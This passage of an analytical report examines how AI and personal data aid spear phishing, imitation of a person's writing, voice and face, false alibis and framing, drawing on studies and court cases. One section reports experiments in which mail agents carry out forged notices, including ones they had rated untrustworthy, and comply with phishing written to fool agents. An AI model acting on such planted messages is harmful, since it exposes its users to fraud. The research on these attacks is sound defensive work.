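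The researcher who wrote emails by hand worked from the same kind of public information as the models, so the higher click rate probably came from choosing and using the details better. But only 99 of those emails arrived, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 17% and 34%. Human-written emails also don't always get more clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, against 12% in the control group. The automated tool produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases. The groups were small and the setting was different, so the rates can't be compared directly with those from Braunschweig.

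Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because they used small models and the university had told employees to expect phishing. More capable models would probably do better, but the experiment can't show how much access to someone's mailbox would add, because all the details came from the open web.

### When the reader is a model

An assistant that handles someone's mail may be the only reader of a forged message before it is acted on. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on notices they rate as not credible. They used 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organization. Some false notices were requests for passwords or payments, while others announced a change of schedule, place or procedure. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. Its user then asked it to carry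 out the action in the notice, and it had simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and changing the calendar.

The table gives the percentage of notices on which each model took the requested action. The second column of figures covers only false notices that the model had rated 3 or lower.

| Model | False notices | False notices it rated untrustworthy | False notices, no rating requested | Genuine notices |
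|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 63 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 73 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 67 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29 | 27 | 48 | 89 |

The models thus acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Making the notices look more like scams lowered the average rating by 0.96 points but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

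The models took harmful actions partly because they believed the false notice and partly because the user had told them to act. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Action on genuine tasks fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less active in general rather than better at telling true notices from false ones.

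The type of request also mattered. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false notice that asked for a password or payment, but acted on 48% of those about schedules, places and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.70 on average. A changed meeting place looks harmless, and the model had no information to check it against. Personal history would help a forger write this kind of notice, because it would supply the right names and a real upcoming meeting. Kanaan and colleagues did not test this, since their organizations were fictional and the notices contained nothing about a real user. Four of their five models were also small, and the strongest one acted on far fewer false notices than the rest.

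Other agents fail to notice the deception. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested nine email agents on phishing messages adapted to the way agents behave. Four detected fewer than 10% of the messages and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests. Agents could safely handle emails from older phishing collections, so good results on those collections are weak evidence that an agent will resist a message written to fool it.

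An agent with access to its user's mailbox and calendar can compare every name and date in a message with the user's records within seconds, which most human readers can't do. But the details will all match if the forger took them from the same mailbox.

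## Imitating a particular person's writing, voice and face

A forged message can have every name and date right and still not sound like its supposed sender. A user's mailbox contains such details, along with thousands of examples of the user's own writing and many of friends' and colleagues' writing. Whether a model can use these examples to imitate someone convincingly depends heavily on who or what is judging. Imitations have mostly failed statistical tests of style, done better with friends of the person imitated, and done best with strangers.

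### How authorship verification works

Authorship verification is statistical testing of whether the same person wrote two texts. Older methods count habits, such as how often a writer uses certain short words or sequences of letters. Many newer ones use a neural network that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Developers train the network on texts by many known authors until arrows for the same author point in similar directions and arrows for different authors point in different ones. The usual measure of the difference is the cosine distance:

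distance = 1 − (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two vectors, A · B is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |A| and |B| are their lengths. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Interpreting a distance between two texts requires knowing how far apart real authors' texts usually are. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured this using LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts, on Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each by 2,144 people. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair, so the test treats any closer pair as the work of one author.

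The test produces both false matches and false mismatches, because some strangers write alike and some people vary their style a lot. Given a random pair of texts by the same person and a random pair by different people, it would score the same-author pair as more similar about 96% of the time. Forensic linguists can also convert a score into a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that score if one person wrote both texts divided by the chance if two people did.

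### Six models and a hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then had six models imitate 100 of the reviewers, chosen because their reviews were unusually consistent in style. They took six reviews by each person and split them into two sets of three. They gave a model one set, about 2,100 words, and asked for a review of a kind of product that the set did not cover. In a simple prompt, they told the model only to learn the style and write the review. In a complex prompt, they also mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

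| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, complex prompt | Average distance, simple | Average distance, complex | Sentences copied exactly, simple | Sentences copied exactly, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 3 |
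| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 34 | 47 |

On average, every model except Gemini produced imitations about as far from the target's reviews as a different person's reviews would be, or farther. The complex prompt slightly improved some models' imitations and made Grok's worse.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simple prompt, it reused about seven whole sentences per reviewer, whereas each reviewer's own two sets of reviews shared fewer than one on average. It also reused sentences with small changes, such as replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part." The ban on copying barely reduced the reuse. Gupta and Ishihara did not rescore the reviews without the copied sentences, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain.

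Copying a person's sentences doesn't count as imitating their style, but it may still serve a forger's purpose. A manager who has never seen the original sentences has no reason to notice them in a forged message. However, anyone who can run a verification test must have genuine samples to compare, and can search those samples for repeated sentences. The person who received the original messages may also recognize the copied sentences.

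Reviewers whose samples were most alike were the easiest to imitate. This held for every model except DeepSeek. It was strongest for Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between how much a reviewer's samples varied and how far the imitation was from the reviewer's own writing. An unusual style made no consistent difference. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because both measurements use the same vectors. But if consistency does help an imitator, most people would be harder to imitate than these 100 reviewers.

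The generated reviews were also recognizable as machine writing. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to sort reviews into seven groups, one for each model and one for people. It was right about 87% of the time and recognized more than 95% of the human reviews. It did worst on Gemini's reviews, which it often mistook for human writing. Some of its best clues were contractions such as "I've." Several of these appear twice in the published list, probably because the texts used differently shaped apostrophes, a difference that ordinary retyping would remove.

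### Why other studies get different results

Elaborate prompts do not seem to make a model better at imitating a particular person's writing. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of other people. Their prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drew up several plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts and voted again. No prompt had a consistent advantage, and six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, although the results from one method, AdHominem, were often close to undecided.

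Some of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by the wrong person. Zeng and Nini suggest that this is partly because GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the people it was imitating, and so lacked their habitual phrases. The effect was largest for emails, where LUAR's rejection rate for imitations was 1.69 times its rate for real emails by the wrong person. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected fewer than 60% of those real emails, so it was a poor test for emails to begin with.

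*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because its verifier accepted about 96% of imitated emails. The study covered 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. A model received a summary of a real text and five other samples by its author, and wrote its own version. The verifier then compared it with the real text. As a control, the researchers ran four of the models with the summary but no samples. In a separate test, a program picked the five most likely authors from the 50 to 150 in each collection. The table averages the results for those four models.

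| Kind of text | Verifier accepts, no samples | Verifier accepts, five samples | Author among top five, no samples | Author among top five, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Email | 85% | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Reddit | 53% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% | 18% | 40% |

The verifier accepted 85% of emails written by a model that had never seen the person's writing and so couldn't have been imitating it. It was probably responding to the subject matter, which the summary had carried over from the real email. The difference between the results with no samples and with five is therefore a better guide to imitation than the acceptance rate, and it is as close as these studies come to measuring data uplift. For emails, five samples raised acceptance by 11 percentage points and more than doubled the chance that the right author was among the top five. Zeng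 and Nini avoided the problem of subject matter by having the model rewrite an unrelated text, and three of their six methods also masked words that reveal the topic.

Among the studies whose design limits this confusion, *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rate. Using fan fiction, the researchers took pairs of passages that a verifier had correctly judged to be by different authors, rewrote one passage in the other author's style, and tested the pair again. Their best result was a 78% success rate for one of five target authors, but the averages for their two main models were 50% and 55%.

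These were small open models, much weaker than GPT 5.2, so the difference must come mostly from the test. The passages averaged about 260 words, against roughly 700 for the Amazon reviews, and a shorter passage gives a verifier less evidence. Alperin and colleagues also used only one verifier. Some rewrites that might pass such a test would still look odd to a reader. In one published example, "He sighed with relief" became "Whew! Finally got some time to breathe," and the next sentences included "Holy crap." Disguising an author was easier than imitating one. After paraphrasing, up to 83% of the fan fiction pairs by the same author, and 92% of the celebrity tweet pairs, looked like the work of different people.

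More samples in the prompt didn't help much either. Wang and colleagues found little change between two samples and ten, and for four of the five fan fiction authors, three stories worked better than the full set of four to eight. So years of someone's email may add little to a prompt that already contains a few good examples. A large archive is more useful for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one person's writing. None of these four studies fine-tuned a recent model on a long personal archive, as an attacker with a whole mailbox could try to do. Alperin and colleagues came closest with a method that fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model, on each target's stories. It succeeded 44% of the time on average.

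### Fooling friends and strangers

Fine-tuning made a large difference when the judges were people. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supplied their message histories, and 114 others who knew them held three-minute text chats, each with either the real person or a model imitating them. The participants knew the purpose of the study and judged after each chat whether they had been talking to a human.

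The best prompted model, a version of Claude, passed as human in 25% of chats. A much smaller model from Meta matched it after fine-tuning on 500 examples of a person's messages. With the full message history it passed in 42% of chats, and adding a system that looked up relevant memories raised this to 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. The real people passed only 71% of the time, because the participants were suspicious. Training cost less than $5 in computing. These results suggest that a private archive helped mainly by teaching the model how someone texts, and that the facts in it added little in such short conversations.

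Being close to the person did little to help people spot the imitation. Friends and siblings who rarely texted the person struggled, while people who texted often or had more experience with AI did better. Questions about the other person's surroundings or current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, worked well. Shi and colleagues treat difficulty with such questions as a lasting weakness of language models, but it depends on the model having no outside information. An agent that can search the web and read its target's calendar and location could answer many of these questions.

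In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the judge chats with the real person and the imitator at the same time. The target was the study's lead author, who supplied 434,085 messages from about ten years, a short autobiography and personality test results. For each reply, software found relevant old messages and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had not been fine-tuned. The judges were 20 of his friends, who did not know that AI was involved.

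In ten rounds, a judge had to choose between the AI and another friend who was also pretending to be the author, and picked the AI seven times. In 20 rounds against the author himself, judges picked the AI seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the results don't establish that the AI was better than a friend or worse than the author. Only six of the 20 judges said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. In an earlier set of games with only human players, judges were right 17 times out of 30, little better than chance, and those who guessed wrong were 72% confident on average.

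The judges commented that the AI overused the author's emojis and catchphrases and did not push back when insulted. When the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and one judge had been to a bachelor party, the AI ignored the reference although it could see the message. The rules also banned the questions a suspicious friend would ask first, such as what one of them had given the other for a birthday. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and assistants can now reach this kind of archive much more easily. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The plugin does not notify the other people in those conversations.

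Strangers are easier to fool than friends. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) also used one volunteer's long message history, and asked people to pick the replies the volunteer had really written. Five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances clearly preferred the real ones. The groups were tiny, but the result is unsurprising, because a stranger can judge only whether a message sounds human.

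A police officer reading a suspect's or victim's messages usually doesn't know the person. Experiments that test officers directly seem to be lacking, so the best evidence comes from murder cases in which the killer imitated the victim without AI. Zeng and Nini describe several. The killers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 sent texts to the victims' families from the victims' own phones to mislead investigators. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, during a trip around the world and then emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists later saw that he used them in a different grammatical role.

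The messages fooled some recipients for a time, partly because of their style and partly because they came from the victims' own phones or during a trip the family knew about, which gave recipients little reason for doubt. These cases are known because the deception eventually failed, so they can't show how often such imitations succeed. They do show that an imitation can delay suspicion for years even if a specialist would detect it, because someone first has to think of asking for an examination.

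### Cloning voices and faces

Imitating a voice or face takes less material than imitating someone's writing. Microsoft researchers reported in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) that their system could copy a voice it hadn't been trained on from a three-second recording. *VASA-1* (2024), also from Microsoft, described a system that turns one photograph and a speech recording into a video of the person talking. A voicemail greeting and a profile picture would be enough for both systems, though an imitation made from so little might not convince the person's family.

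People are poor at detecting these imitations. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognized a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. Average accuracy was about 56% across all kinds of fake and 57% for video, and neither figure was reliably better than guessing. Both publications predate the systems of 2026, so people probably do no better now unless they have learned what to look for.

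The listeners in the voice study did not know the speakers. A mother might be better at detecting a clone of her son's voice, as acquaintances were with text messages, but she might also be frightened and hearing it over a bad phone line. Laboratory listeners also know that some of the voices are artificial, which should make them more suspicious than someone answering an ordinary call.

Access to private data probably adds little to the cloning of a voice or face when the target has posted videos online. It matters more for people who post nothing, whose voice and face may be recorded only in their own or their relatives' photo libraries. In either case, a caller using a cloned voice still has to know what to say, and could learn from the son's messages what he calls his mother and where he is supposed to be that day.

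## False alibis and material that frames someone

A false alibi given to a detective may have to hold up for months, while other people collect phone records, camera footage and witness statements that the person giving it has never seen. A caller who imitates someone's son, by contrast, has to fool the mother for only a few minutes. Material that frames someone also doesn't have to hold up for as long as an alibi, because it does much of its damage once someone makes an arrest, suspends an employee or shares a recording, even if the truth comes out a week later.

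### How many checks a falsehood can survive

Suppose a man falsely tells a detective that he was at his sister's apartment on Tuesday evening. He can fake messages and a photograph to support this, but he can't control the phone company's location records, the neighbor's doorbell camera, the bus company's ticket data or what his sister remembers. Any of these might contradict him, and he doesn't know which ones the detective will check.

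A simple model shows how quickly the risk adds up. If each outside record would expose the claim with probability p, and the records are independent of one another, then

chance of surviving k checks = (1 − p)^k

| Number of checks (k) | Survival if p = 0.3 | Survival if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |

The values of p are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any p between 0 and 1. The danger comes largely from how little people check, because a mediocre lie is likely to pass one check but unlikely to pass five.

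The last column shows what personal history might add. Someone who can search his own mailbox and calendar can pick a story that fits his existing receipts and bookings, which makes a contradiction less likely. If that lowered p from 0.3 to 0.1, his claim would survive five checks more than three times as often. If nobody checked, the lie would have worked without the search. The search also helps only with records he can learn about from his mailbox or calendar. If it lowered p to 0.1 for three of the five records and left the other two at 0.3, the claim would survive 36% of the time.

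A suspect who names the bus he took sounds more credible than one who says he "got a bus," but he also tells the detective which bus's camera footage to request. An assistant that adds specifics to a false alibi may therefore increase the number of records that can expose it, a risk that added detail doesn't carry in a phishing email.

The model overstates how well checking works, because some false alibis are harder to expose than others. Suppose half have a p of 0.1 and half have a p of 0.5. The average is still 0.3 and 70% still survive one check, but 31% survive five checks instead of 17%, because the weak alibis fail early and those that remain are mostly strong. The model can also understate the effect of checking, because a single strong record can expose a false alibi. DNA may have a p close to 1, however carefully the alibi was fitted to the other records.

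The harm done by framing material depends on how many checks take place before someone acts on it. If police arrest a person on the strength of a screenshot and examine five records over the following months, every fabricated screenshot leads to an arrest, although only 17% would survive until trial. One check before the arrest would prevent 30% of these arrests, and a second would prevent another 21%. But checking first also delays action in genuine cases. When a court has forbidden someone to contact an alleged victim because the victim may be in danger, police who wait for phone records before enforcing the order may act too late.

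### Darron Lee's questions to ChatGPT

The closest public example of an AI-assisted alibi is a murder case that has not yet gone to trial. Prosecutors accuse Darron Lee, a former NFL linebacker, of killing his girlfriend, Gabriella Perpetuo, at their home near Chattanooga, Tennessee, in February 2026. At a hearing in March, they displayed messages that they said Lee had sent to ChatGPT before calling 911. In one message, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutor alleges ex-NFL player Darron Lee consulted AI bot*, the user described Perpetuo's injuries as "self inflicted," wrote that she wasn't waking up and asked what to do. In another, the user asked about the physical signs of a slip and fall in a bathroom or shower. Lee later told deputies that she might have fallen in the shower.

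Law&Crime's *'Meh, ice it.'* gives more of the conversation. When Lee asked whether hitting something could cause wounds like stab punctures, ChatGPT replied that a fall sometimes could, though the wounds would not usually look like clean knife wounds. It asked where the wounds were and how deep, and offered to help "sanity-check" whether they were consistent with a fall. When he mentioned that both her eyes were swollen, it said this called for immediate help.

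Someone inventing a story about a fall would want help checking it against the injuries, but so might someone who had found an injured person and didn't know what had happened. District Attorney Coty Wamp argued that Lee was using ChatGPT as a "legal advisor" on how to cover up a crime scene. The messages shown in court contained no admission, and Mike Little, Lee's public defender at the hearing, told the judge, "Something happened but we don't know what happened."

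The shower account had to fit evidence that Lee did not control. An arrest affidavit described extensive blood in different areas of the house and attempts to clean some of it up. Investigators reported that Perpetuo had a stab wound to the abdomen and an apparent bite mark, and a detective testified that her neck was broken. She also had stab wounds on her legs, but her pants had no matching cuts, which Wamp said suggested that someone had put the pants on her afterward.

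Anyone who tries out a story on an assistant risks leaving a dated record of it, and Lee's chat log became one more record that could contradict him. NBC Sports' *Darron Lee used ChatGPT for advice on dealing with “unresponsive” person* reported that the message about an unresponsive person came from Lee's phone, which ties it to him more closely than an anonymous search would. Prosecutors put the conversation about 12 hours before the 911 call, but in body camera footage Lee told officers that he had been asleep for a long time and called 911 when Perpetuo didn't respond. If the times are right, they may damage his defense more than anything he typed. The log also contains the explanation that the injury was self-inflicted, while Lee described a fall to deputies.

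Henson, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, described the exchange as being about how to create an alibi for the injuries, which fits the broad sense of "alibi". But prosecutors have not presented any document, image or message that ChatGPT invented for Lee to show to police. Lee typed in the details himself, and nothing made public suggests that ChatGPT drew on its memory of him or on a connected account, so on this evidence, access to stored data about him contributed nothing.

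A grand jury indicted Lee for murder in June. Prosecutors dropped a separate charge of tampering with evidence to focus on the murder charge, and had not yet decided whether to seek the death penalty, according to Associated Press' *Ex-NFL linebacker Darron Lee indicted on murder charge in death of partner* (2026). On July 8, his new lawyer entered no plea, which the court treats as not guilty, and Lee remained in jail without bond (WDEF's *Former District Attorney Neil Pinkston enters no plea* (2026)). Without the tampering charge, a murder conviction would not directly settle whether Lee used ChatGPT to invent an account.

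One pending case can't show how often people use AI this way. An alibi that works doesn't lead to a case, and when one fails, police may record the lie without asking whether the suspect used AI to write it. Most false excuses also go to employers, insurers and partners, who seldom check more than one detail. If assistants are already helping people make up alibis, most of those alibis are probably for these audiences, who would at most make one phone call to check a false hospital visit.

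### Screenshots from former partners

Melissa Sims called the police during an argument with her boyfriend in Florida in November 2024, and they arrested her for battery. A judge ordered her not to contact him. Police later arrested her again for breaking that order, because of a text message to him that appeared to come from her. Sims says her former boyfriend made the message with AI. She told Pradelli and Mettendorf (2026), in an interview for *'No one verified the evidence'*, that she had spent two days in jail. The Orlando television station WFTV reported 24 hours.

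Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charge that Sims had broken the order, and by then she had already been to jail. In December 2025, a jury also acquitted her of the original battery charge. Sims told WFTV that phone company records had proved the messages weren't hers, and that a judge had doubted anyone would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested.

She alleges that AI was used. In *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, LaGrone interviewed an unnamed woman from Naples, Florida, in what appears to be the same case, and reported that the former boyfriend denies creating the text. "Everything was a screenshot," the woman said, and nobody could produce the original message. Ordinary editing software can fake a screenshot, and the published accounts don't establish which tool, if any, someone used here.

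If the text was fake, it hardly needed to be a good imitation, because the order banned all contact and any message from Sims would have broken it. Whoever made it had to know that the order existed and what a text from her would look like on a phone, both of which a former partner would know without searching anyone's mailbox.

Roy Richardson, a security executive, told WFTV that this kind of forgery used to require "specialized people running specialized programs." That is true of convincing video but doubtful for text messages. In Coral Springs, also in Florida, prosecutors accused a woman of faking threatening texts to get a restraining order against a man she had met on a dating app. NBC Miami's *Woman Allegedly Faked Threatening Texts to Get Restraining Order Against Man* does not attribute the texts to AI. AI may save some effort in faking screenshots, but people could already deceive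 police and courts with ones made by hand.

A second screenshot case in Florida ended much faster. On October 14, 2026, a high school near Tampa received an email with what looked like an Instagram post in which one of its students threatened to shoot people there. Detectives interviewed the boy, found that he hadn't posted it and traced the image to his former girlfriend, a 15-year-old who had once attended the school. 快科技's *15岁少女用AI修图* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, said the hoax was exposed less than a day after the email was sent. The sheriff's office said the girl admitted sending the email and knowing that AI had altered the picture. The school did not punish the boy.

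Police arrested the girl on three charges. The most serious, making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting, carries up to 15 years in prison. She is charged with making the threat herself, although she allegedly meant it to look like someone else's. She is a minor, and the accusations have not been resolved.

Both cases involved a screenshot and, allegedly, a former partner with a grievance. The order of events may explain why one lasted a day and the other eight months. A threat against a school brings in detectives at once, and in Tampa they questioned the boy and traced the image before anyone disciplined him. In Sims's case, by her account, the arrest came first, and she and her lawyer had to get the evidence examined. There is less evidence that the quality of the forgery made the difference, because the sheriff's office hasn't disclosed how its detectives spotted the editing.

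Greater awareness of forged messages also gives guilty people an excuse. When police in Boca Raton arrested a man for allegedly sending threatening messages to his former girlfriend, he suggested that she might have made them with AI "somehow," according to Boca Post's *Boca Raton Man Arrested on Cyberstalking Charge*. The case was still pending when that report was published, and his suggestion may be true. Blaming AI takes no preparation or personal data, so it is an easier defense to offer than an invented evening at a sister's apartment. Phone company records can disprove it by showing that a message was real, just as they can show that a message was false.

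### A colleague and a confidant

In January 2024, people around Pikesville High School in Maryland began sharing a recording in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to disparage Black students and Jewish people. Eiswert said from the start that it was fake, and experts later concluded that AI had generated it. By then, the school had received a flood of angry calls, and police were patrolling his home because of threats.

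Prosecutors accused Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Court records show that Eiswert had recently told Darien his contract would not be renewed. In April 2025, Darien received four months in jail for disrupting school operations. He had entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant acknowledges the evidence without admitting guilt (Associated Press' *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail*).

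This recording could do harm even if no official believed it, because its audience was the school community, where each person could pass it on without any check on it. The script was also believable in context because it had the principal complaining about students' test-taking, which a principal would plausibly discuss with staff. A colleague would know that without help from an AI system.

The most detailed use of private knowledge was in a British stalking case. In May 2026, Paris Shears, from Southampton, began receiving AI-generated intimate images of herself on Instagram. The two accounts that sent them had no profile pictures, but their messages mentioned private experiences she had shared with an abusive former partner, and she suspected him. In August, someone left a parcel at the end of her road. A restraining order banned the former partner from the road, so the parcel's position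 seemed to confirm that he had brought it and stopped at the boundary.

The sender was Jakob Ward, a friend Shears had known since she was 16. According to Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026), Ward knew about the order and its limits. Shears had also confided in him about the stalking as it happened, so he could find out whether she still blamed the wrong man. Police identified him from DNA in the parcel. He admitted stalking and creating an intimate image, among other offenses, and on October 16 a judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

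AI made the abuse worse but contributed little to the framing. The images showed Shears and contained nothing that pointed to her former partner. Suspicion fell on him because of the private knowledge in the messages and the place where Ward left the parcel, and Ward could have managed both without AI. Like the courts in Garrett's false confession cases, Shears misjudged who else could have the inside knowledge.

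The campaign lasted more than ten weeks partly because the early checks were weak. When Shears first reported the messages, police believed they came from an internet address outside the UK, which neither identified Ward nor cleared the former partner. Ward exposed himself by adding a parcel to a deception that had until then been entirely online, which gave police a much stronger record.

### An invented suspect and an accused detective

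In October 2025, a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, told police that a stranger had broken into her home, then called again to say that he had sexually battered her. She showed officers a photograph of the man, but they found no evidence of a crime at the house. In Fox 13's *St. Pete police say woman faked crime using AI-generated image*, a police spokeswoman explained that a detective recognized the picture as part of an online prank in which people use AI to add a homeless man to a photo of their own home and send it to relatives.

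Investigators found the picture in a deleted folder. The woman had made it with ChatGPT days before the alleged attack. She told police she had lied while dealing with depression and seeking attention, and later pleaded no contest to making a false report. The court put her on probation and fined her, according to Marcus in *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story*.

The man in the picture did not exist, so the case lacks the innocent victim that framing normally requires. A real man who resembled him could still have been in trouble if officers had circulated the image. The only personal detail was probably the interior of the woman's home, which she could photograph herself. As with Lee's chats, the device kept a dated record. The date alone disproved her story, since she could not have photographed an intruder days before he arrived. Her choice of a popular prank also gave her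 away. Police might have taken longer to dismiss an original image, although the lack of any signs of a break-in would have counted against it.

In all these cases, someone outside the justice system offered the material and the police could test it, but in a case in Derbyshire, England, the suspect is a detective. The Derbyshire force announced in June 2026 that it was criminally investigating whether one of its officers had perverted the course of justice by using AI to "create evidential material in a number of cases" (Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026)). Irish Legal News' *England* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the detective had a chatbot write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support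 charges. Prosecutors are reviewing a number of rape convictions.

This may or may not amount to framing. One source told Irish Legal News that the officer used "good-sounding words" to get results he thought were justified. Inventing a symptom or statement would be personalized fabrication, but describing true facts in stronger words would not. The people convicted may be guilty or innocent, and the review has to determine which in each case. The details presumably came from police files or the officer's own knowledge of the cases, and no account of the allegations mentions an assistant's memory.

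If the allegations are true, the summary was slanted at a stage where checking is unusually weak. A prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges relies on the police to have compared the summary with the underlying interviews. If the officer responsible for that comparison slanted the summary, the prosecutor may make the decision without anyone having properly checked it, even though several people have handled the file.

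As of late August, the investigation was continuing without charges. By then Alex Murray, who heads the national center for police use of AI, had told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026)). In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. The allegation is that the officer used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, so this may be a different officer.

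### Where the personal knowledge came from

| Case | Personal knowledge used | Who supplied it | What AI made, or allegedly made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Tennessee | The victim's injuries | The accused, by typing it in | Answers to his questions |
| Sims, Florida | The no-contact order | A former partner, by her account | A text message |
| School threat, Florida | The boy's Instagram account | A former girlfriend, allegedly | An altered screenshot |
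| Eiswert, Maryland | The principal's voice and work | A colleague, according to prosecutors | A voice recording |
| Shears, England | Private experiences and the limits of a restraining order | A close friend | Intimate images and a video |
| False report, Florida | Probably the woman's own home | The woman herself | A photo of an intruder |
| Detective, England | Details of criminal cases | Probably the detective, from police files | Statements and case summaries |

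No documented case of a false alibi or of framing yet depends on an assistant's long-term memory or a connected mailbox. In each case here, the information seems to have come from someone who already knew it, and AI at most turned it into text, sound or pictures.

This is only weak evidence that memory adds nothing. Google's Personal Intelligence is less than a year old, and criminal cases move slowly. Sims waited eight months for prosecutors to drop one charge, and Lee had not stood trial five months after his girlfriend's death. News reports also rarely mention whether an assistant's memory was on, so some reported cases could have involved it. But investigators do read chat logs, as they did in Lee's case, so if many suspects were building alibis from their stored histories, some examples should begin to appear in court.

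Such cases of framing may be rare because the people with the strongest motive are often former partners, colleagues and friends who already know the victim. An assistant that could search the victim's messages would give them little useful new information. It would help a stranger far more, since a stranger could learn from Shears's messages some of what Ward had learned through years of friendship. For an alibi, an assistant would mainly search the suspect's own history faster and more thoroughly than he could. Whether the alibi holds up depends on how many of the records the detective checks are also in the suspect's mailbox.

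## How investigators and courts test disputed material

Investigators may check a false alibi in many ways, but a disputed recording has to pass only a light check before an American jury can see it. To authenticate the recording under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering it needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. Iowa's rule uses the same words, and Hruska (2026) describes the burden there as "not high."

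A witness can often meet this standard by recognizing distinctive details, such as a family nickname or a mention of a recent hospital visit in a threatening text. A forger who has the victim's personal history could include the same details, but the judge doesn't have to estimate how many other people could have known them.

Jurors are supposed to catch fabricated evidence that the judge admits. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a forthcoming paper in which three legal scholars question this arrangement. They argue that it relies on an unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. In the laboratory studies of voice clones and deepfakes, people did little better than guessing, which gives some reason to doubt this premise.

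### A bedroom and a tattoo

The Iowa Supreme Court applied the ordinary standard to a possible deepfake in *State v. Amyda*, decided on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's digital history. The defense argued, according to Brown's *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026), that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The defense also invoked the best-evidence rule, which allows copies unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity.

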